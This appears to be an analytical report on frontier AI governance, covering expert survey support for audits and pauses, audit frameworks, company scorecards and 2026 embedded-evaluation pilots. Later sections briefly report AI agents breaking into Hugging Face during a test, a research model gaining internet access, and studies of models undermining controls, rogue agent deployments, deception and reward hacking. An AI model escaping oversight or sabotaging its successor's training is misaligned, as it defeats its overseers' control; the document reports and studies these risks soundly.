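The last four rows show the opposite pattern. Avoiding capability jumps would stop a company from releasing a model far more capable than its rivals' models, yet company staff liked the idea more than outsiders did. They were also much keener on scrutiny by other companies. The averages and standard errors imply that none of the 18 employees who gave an opinion on such scrutiny disagreed with it, whereas six of the other 14 respondents did. Employees may have welcomed the chance to examine rivals' models, and outsiders may have doubted that competitors would scrutinize each other well.

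No difference on any single practice was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues ran many comparisons, and even if two groups have identical views, 50 tests at the usual 5% level will produce two or three apparent differences by chance. They therefore used a stricter standard, under which the most striking difference in a set of 50 tests would count only if results like it had less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. With groups this small, a real difference could easily fail that test.

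Company staff may have been warier of pauses and governments specifically, but the figures do not show that they disliked binding practices in general.

### What "third-party audit" can mean

The 2023 statement could cover many different auditing arrangements. In January 2026, for example, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which differ in how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

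| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between a company's documents and its practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and undisclosed training runs |
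| 3. High | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several audit teams with full access, inspections at short notice and records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

An auditor at the first level might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the third level, the auditor might confirm that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Either audit could satisfy the survey's statement. Brundage and colleagues believed only the first level was achievable when they wrote. They expected the second to become possible during 2026 and thought the top two needed further research.

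Definitions also differ on what auditors should examine. The 2023 statement was about models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a sound audit of one model can give a misleading picture. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards. The European Union's Code of Practice requires independent outsiders to evaluate models, whereas an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. A company could do well in one and badly in the other.

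Companies have described a more modest role for outsiders. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims or to supplement its expertise "where appropriate". This wording lets a company decide that an assessment is not appropriate.

Auditors' independence varies just as much. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company and, at the third level and above, want someone else to fund the audit. That would rule out the ordinary commercial arrangement that "commission" suggests.

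Audits also differ in who learns the results. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for public disclosure: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They list another four for serious concerns: the evaluator may have no formal procedure to follow, or may report to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government. These two choices alone allow 16 kinds of audit. The weakest is one that outsiders never learn about and nobody has a duty to act on, and the strongest gives the public a detailed report and alerts a government to serious problems.

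Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a company can remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. The UK catalogue had already listed some terms for outside evaluators in 2023 but left many of these choices to companies.

Two of the survey's researchers, Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the Brundage paper, and Anderljung also worked on the Charnock paper. This overlap supports the survey team's hope that agreement in principle would lead to detailed work. But much remained to be decided. In January 2026, nearly three years after 50 of 51 experts endorsed third-party audits, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they defined it did not yet exist.

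### A precedent in AI ethics

Something similar had happened with principles for ethical AI. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents from governments, companies, research bodies and other organisations. They found convergence on five principles: transparency (in 73 of the documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

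The documents differed, however, over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Among guidelines that endorsed responsibility, for instance, some assigned it to developers and others to designers, institutions or the industry. They also differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable or only people could.

The parallel with the 2023 survey is close but not exact. An audit is more concrete than a principle such as fairness, and outsiders can at least check whether one took place. But Jobin and colleagues could read each guideline to find out what its authors meant. The survey's respondents all rated the same sentence and did not have to explain their answers, so any differences in what they meant remain hidden.

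### Questions that would test the agreement

A better questionnaire would ask people to choose between policies. Saris and colleagues discuss questions with "item-specific" answers, which describe the thing in question instead of asking for agreement. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) notes that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, adopted this approach. Saris and colleagues warned in 2010 that remarkably little research had compared this format with agree/disagree questions, so the change is not certain to improve every answer. On audits, though, respondents would at least have to be clear about what they wanted.

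| Subject | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How long should a company hold back a model for an audit? | Not at all; up to two weeks; up to three months; as long as the auditor needs |
| Choice of auditor | Who should choose the auditor? | The company; an industry body; a regulator |
| Access | What should the auditor be able to examine? | The released model; versions without safeguards as well; internal systems and staff as well |
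| Publication | What should the public learn? | Nothing; that the audit took place; a summary; a detailed report |
| Bad result | What should happen if the auditor finds a serious danger? | The company decides; the board decides; the company must wait until the auditor is satisfied |
| Starting date | When should this begin? | Now; within two years; when models reach a stated level of capability |

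Two people who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement could give opposite answers to all of these questions. If most experts chose similar answers, the field would have something close to a standard. If they split, researchers would know which part of the policy to work on.

The questionnaire could also test when respondents stop supporting a practice, by asking whether they would still want an audit if it delayed a release by two weeks, three months or a year, and if a less careful rival would release first. The Unjournal's reviewer had asked a similar question about delays. In a small survey, it is better to ask everyone every version than to give different groups different versions. With 51 respondents split into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups could be as much as 27 percentage points, even if the respondents were a random sample. People who see every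 version may try to look consistent, so some should start with the longest delay and others with the shortest.

Respondents should also explain their answers, at least for a few practices. Someone who rejects a three-month delay because they think audits are useless disagrees with the policy itself, but someone who thinks no auditor is competent yet might support it later.

To learn what experts mean by each practice, researchers would have to ask about far fewer of them. Six questions about each of the 50 practices would make 300 questions, which would take over an hour at the original survey's pace of 13 seconds each. Few of the experts who gave GovAI 11 minutes would finish. A survey of eight practices would have 48 questions, about as many as the original, although harder questions would take longer to answer.

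## Whether companies did what the lists said

By the end of October 2023, 15 researchers had scored six companies against the UK catalogue, using the safety policies the companies published on the same day as the catalogue. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, written for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

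### The first scores

For each of the catalogue's 42 practices, a company received 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" did, and none if it did not. At least two people checked every score. The reviewers converted each company's percentage of the 84 possible points into a grade from A to F.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 (calculated) | Grade | Strong area | Main loss of points |
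|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Responsible capability scaling | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Fairly even, with strict internal control of data | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
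| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Research on risks | Security of model weights, and misuse |

Only one point separated OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the order of those three isn't meaningful. The scoring also gave half marks for "maybe", which inflates the low scores. A company with an ambiguous answer on every practice would have scored 50%, two points more than Meta.

All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too broad and suggested tightening it. None of the companies met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess their training data or preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. No company did particularly well at sharing information with governments. Similarly, support in the GovAI survey was highest for general statements and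 lower for giving governments advance notice.

The review measured what companies wrote. Anthropic lost points on training data because it apparently thought the government was asking only about users' data. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points on capability scaling because they had not finished their policies, and Microsoft lost points because it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one. Any of these companies could have been doing more than its document described. A company could also earn full marks for a plan it never carried out, and nobody could have detected this four days after publication.

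The review's title also calls the catalogue "best practice", a term the government had avoided in October. The government never expected a company to adopt all 42 practices, so a score of 82% does not mean that a company broke a promise. The July commitments to the White House are a fairer test in this respect, because the companies had agreed to them.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

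Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed much of the initial disagreement on ambiguous commitments and differences in how much detail companies published.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple satisfied four. Scores varied even more between indicators:

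| What the company had to show | Companies that did (of 16) |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Its red teaming covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It has a programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |
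| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, at 17%. Across its three indicators, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven companies, including Meta, earned none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two.

Companies may have done security work that they didn't disclose, so this doesn't mean that 83% of the work was missing. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. Wang and colleagues still thought that companies could disclose more, because for each of the three indicators at least one company had published evidence.

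Some high scores are just as misleading. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but companies that make no such models received the points automatically. Among the eight that make them, the average was 84%. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although the researchers could not establish that its members shared information about risks there. Every company also reports what its models can do, but these reports also serve as marketing.

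Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed anything. OpenAI was red-teaming its models before July 2023 and would probably have continued without a promise to the White House. The researchers recommended that future commitments require each company to report, perhaps six months later, what it had done to meet them, which the White House had not required.

### The AI Safety Index

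The most regular scoring comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI averaged the grades.

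| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment column comes closest to measuring what companies did. It covers the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, the access they gave to outside testers, and their rewards for people who find flaws. The experts graded work reported as done, whereas the Leverhulme reviewers also gave credit for plans. But most of the reports came from the companies, and FLI acknowledged that it could not verify them.

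The grades also depend on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that FLI has long argued for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the panel share its concerns. One of the seven panel members, Robert Trager, had also answered the GovAI survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers add the safety controls. A different panel might well have graded every company higher, but it would probably still have found a wide gap between the top three companies and the bottom two, because DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework to assess.

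### What the written policies contain

In October 2023, only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar policies, which is the clearest change since the lists appeared. METR compared the twelve documents and recorded which elements each contained.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) | Companies without it |
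|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
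| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Only six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. As in the survey and the Leverhulme review, the elements that every company accepts are those that leave it the most freedom. For example, a company can count almost any board committee as oversight, while a promise to stop training is harder to reinterpret.

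METR recorded only whether a policy contained each element, and for oversight it counted an intention as enough. When Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of the same companies' policies against risk management standards, the median score was 18%. METR also came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, so its list partly reflects its own view of what they should contain.

The comparison is also out of date, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and METR's *Published company policies* page has since listed version 3.1. The change matters most for the row on halting development.

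### Outside audits

Fifty of the 51 experts in the GovAI survey supported third-party audits, and outside evaluators had gained a good deal of access by late 2026. In September, leading AI companies promised to give them employee-like access. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions.

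Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind a report that METR published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

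METR, an outside group, had reached an uncomfortable conclusion about a company and published it, which ARC had no right to do after it tested GPT-4. But METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked why, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not show it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

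OpenAI made its own announcement on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors, each with a particular subject:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
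- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. It described the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
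- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

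Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for the report's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

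Whether these arrangements are the audits the 50 experts had in mind depends on the definition of an audit. Apollo's work comes close to Shevlane and colleagues' definition, under which an audit leads toward a judgement on a model's safety. METR's November report on Anthropic does not, because it concerns the speed of research, not the safety of a particular model. Apollo's publication rights give it no authority over a release. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

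### Pausing

Pausing had 92% support in the survey, and eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had conditions for halting development.

According to the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). FLI advised the company to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments".

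Around the time they weakened these pledges, companies began to speak more favorably about pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI noted that every such call depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms all could verify. Nobody had specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

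Both companies then paused without waiting for anyone. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

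On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

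OpenAI paused in response to an incident, and Anthropic paused on a general judgement that it needed more time. Neither company said it paused because a model had reached a threshold fixed in advance, which is the trigger that responsible capability scaling is supposed to use. Such pauses are hard to predict from the written policies and equally hard to rely on, because a company that pauses at its own discretion can decide next time that a pause is unnecessary.

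The training delays were also short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Withholding new models from the public probably costs a company more than delaying training, because it gives up sales in the meantime. Withholding also matches the 2023 lists most closely, since the UK catalogue had told companies to restrict access when their safeguards were not ready.

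### Assessment before internal use

Assessing a model before internal use had ranked only 45th of the survey's 50 practices. Opinion has changed more on this practice than on the other two.

Part of the reason is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor.

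Outside evaluators had already begun to look at this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used models and information shared by companies to assess whether their internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

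Company policies have been slower to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, applies its risk assessment process to released models but only "in some cases" to models in internal use. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

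By November OpenAI had moved some way toward this. It now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards for each, and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. As an experiment, Anthropic will instead wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

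The companies wrote these recent descriptions themselves, and a review that always ends in approval would still fit them. Apollo's work at OpenAI should provide better evidence, because one of the claims Apollo will check is that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use.

### Why companies fell short

Companies have adopted the listed practices unevenly, and general versions more readily than demanding ones. One explanation is that they never agreed to the demanding versions. Employees who supported "audits" in 2023 may have pictured a few weeks of testing on the company's terms. If so, a company that offers such testing has not broken its word. The other explanation is that companies did want strict practices but found that adopting them would put them at too great a disadvantage if rivals did not. Participants at the GovAI workshop had named racing and collective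 action problems among the obstacles.

Some of the revised pause pledges mention competitors explicitly, which fits the competition explanation. White's reason for the redactions fits it too. But a company that had never wanted to pause would also find "only if everyone else does" a convenient condition, because it sounds responsible and is unlikely to be met. The reasons companies give are therefore weak evidence for this explanation.

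The companies' behaviour is more useful evidence, and some of it counts against competition as the main cause. Half of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments showed no sign of offering rewards for reports of flaws in their AI systems. Competition hardly explains this, because rewarding such reports doesn't oblige a company to delay a release. Wang and colleagues found the low score surprising, since companies have an incentive to publicise these rewards to attract more reports. The companies competing hardest also scored best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74% on the commitments, against 41% for the other ten. This comparison can't settle the matter, because large companies publish more and the commitments suited them better, but it suggests that competition alone doesn't explain who falls short.

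Competition can also raise standards. Mowshowitz describes Altman's September pledge on outside evaluators as a response to Anthropic's. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Altman's pledge, so at least one company did not wait for its rivals.

Pausing is different because a company that pauses gives up its lead. The competition explanation is plausible here, but the short pauses of autumn 2026 barely test it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have stopped for six months, or whether Anthropic would have delayed training if a rival had been about to overtake it.

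A survey could separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask company employees whether they would accept a three-month delay for an audit, first on the assumption that rivals release on schedule and then on the assumption that every rival has to wait as well. With invented figures, the answers might look like this:

| | Would accept the delay if rivals release on schedule | Would accept it if all rivals wait too |
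|---|---|---|
| Competition is the obstacle | 30% | 85% |
| They never agreed to a strict audit | 30% | 35% |

Support is equally low in the first column, so a survey covering only the present situation could not distinguish the two. Senior managers would have to take part, since they make the decision, and researchers would need to check their answers against what their companies do.

A law that requires the same audit from every company removes most of the disadvantage of acting alone, so a company held back by competition should welcome one. In its AI Safety Index, FLI found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' public reassurances did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. A company can have good reasons to oppose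 a badly drafted bill, so it would be more informative to see whether it proposes an alternative that requires the same audit and says who can stop a release.

The evidence so far suggests that the explanation differs by practice. Companies seem never to have agreed on what an outside audit should involve, and competition now mainly affects how much of the results they will publish. Lack of agreement and competition probably both apply to pausing, since the 2023 statement did not specify how much danger would justify a pause, and a long one would be expensive. Both matter less for internal use, because most people had not yet seen it as urgent. There is not yet a public example of the hardest case, in which an outside evaluator reports a serious danger in a finished model, the company disagrees, and a competitor's release is a week away.
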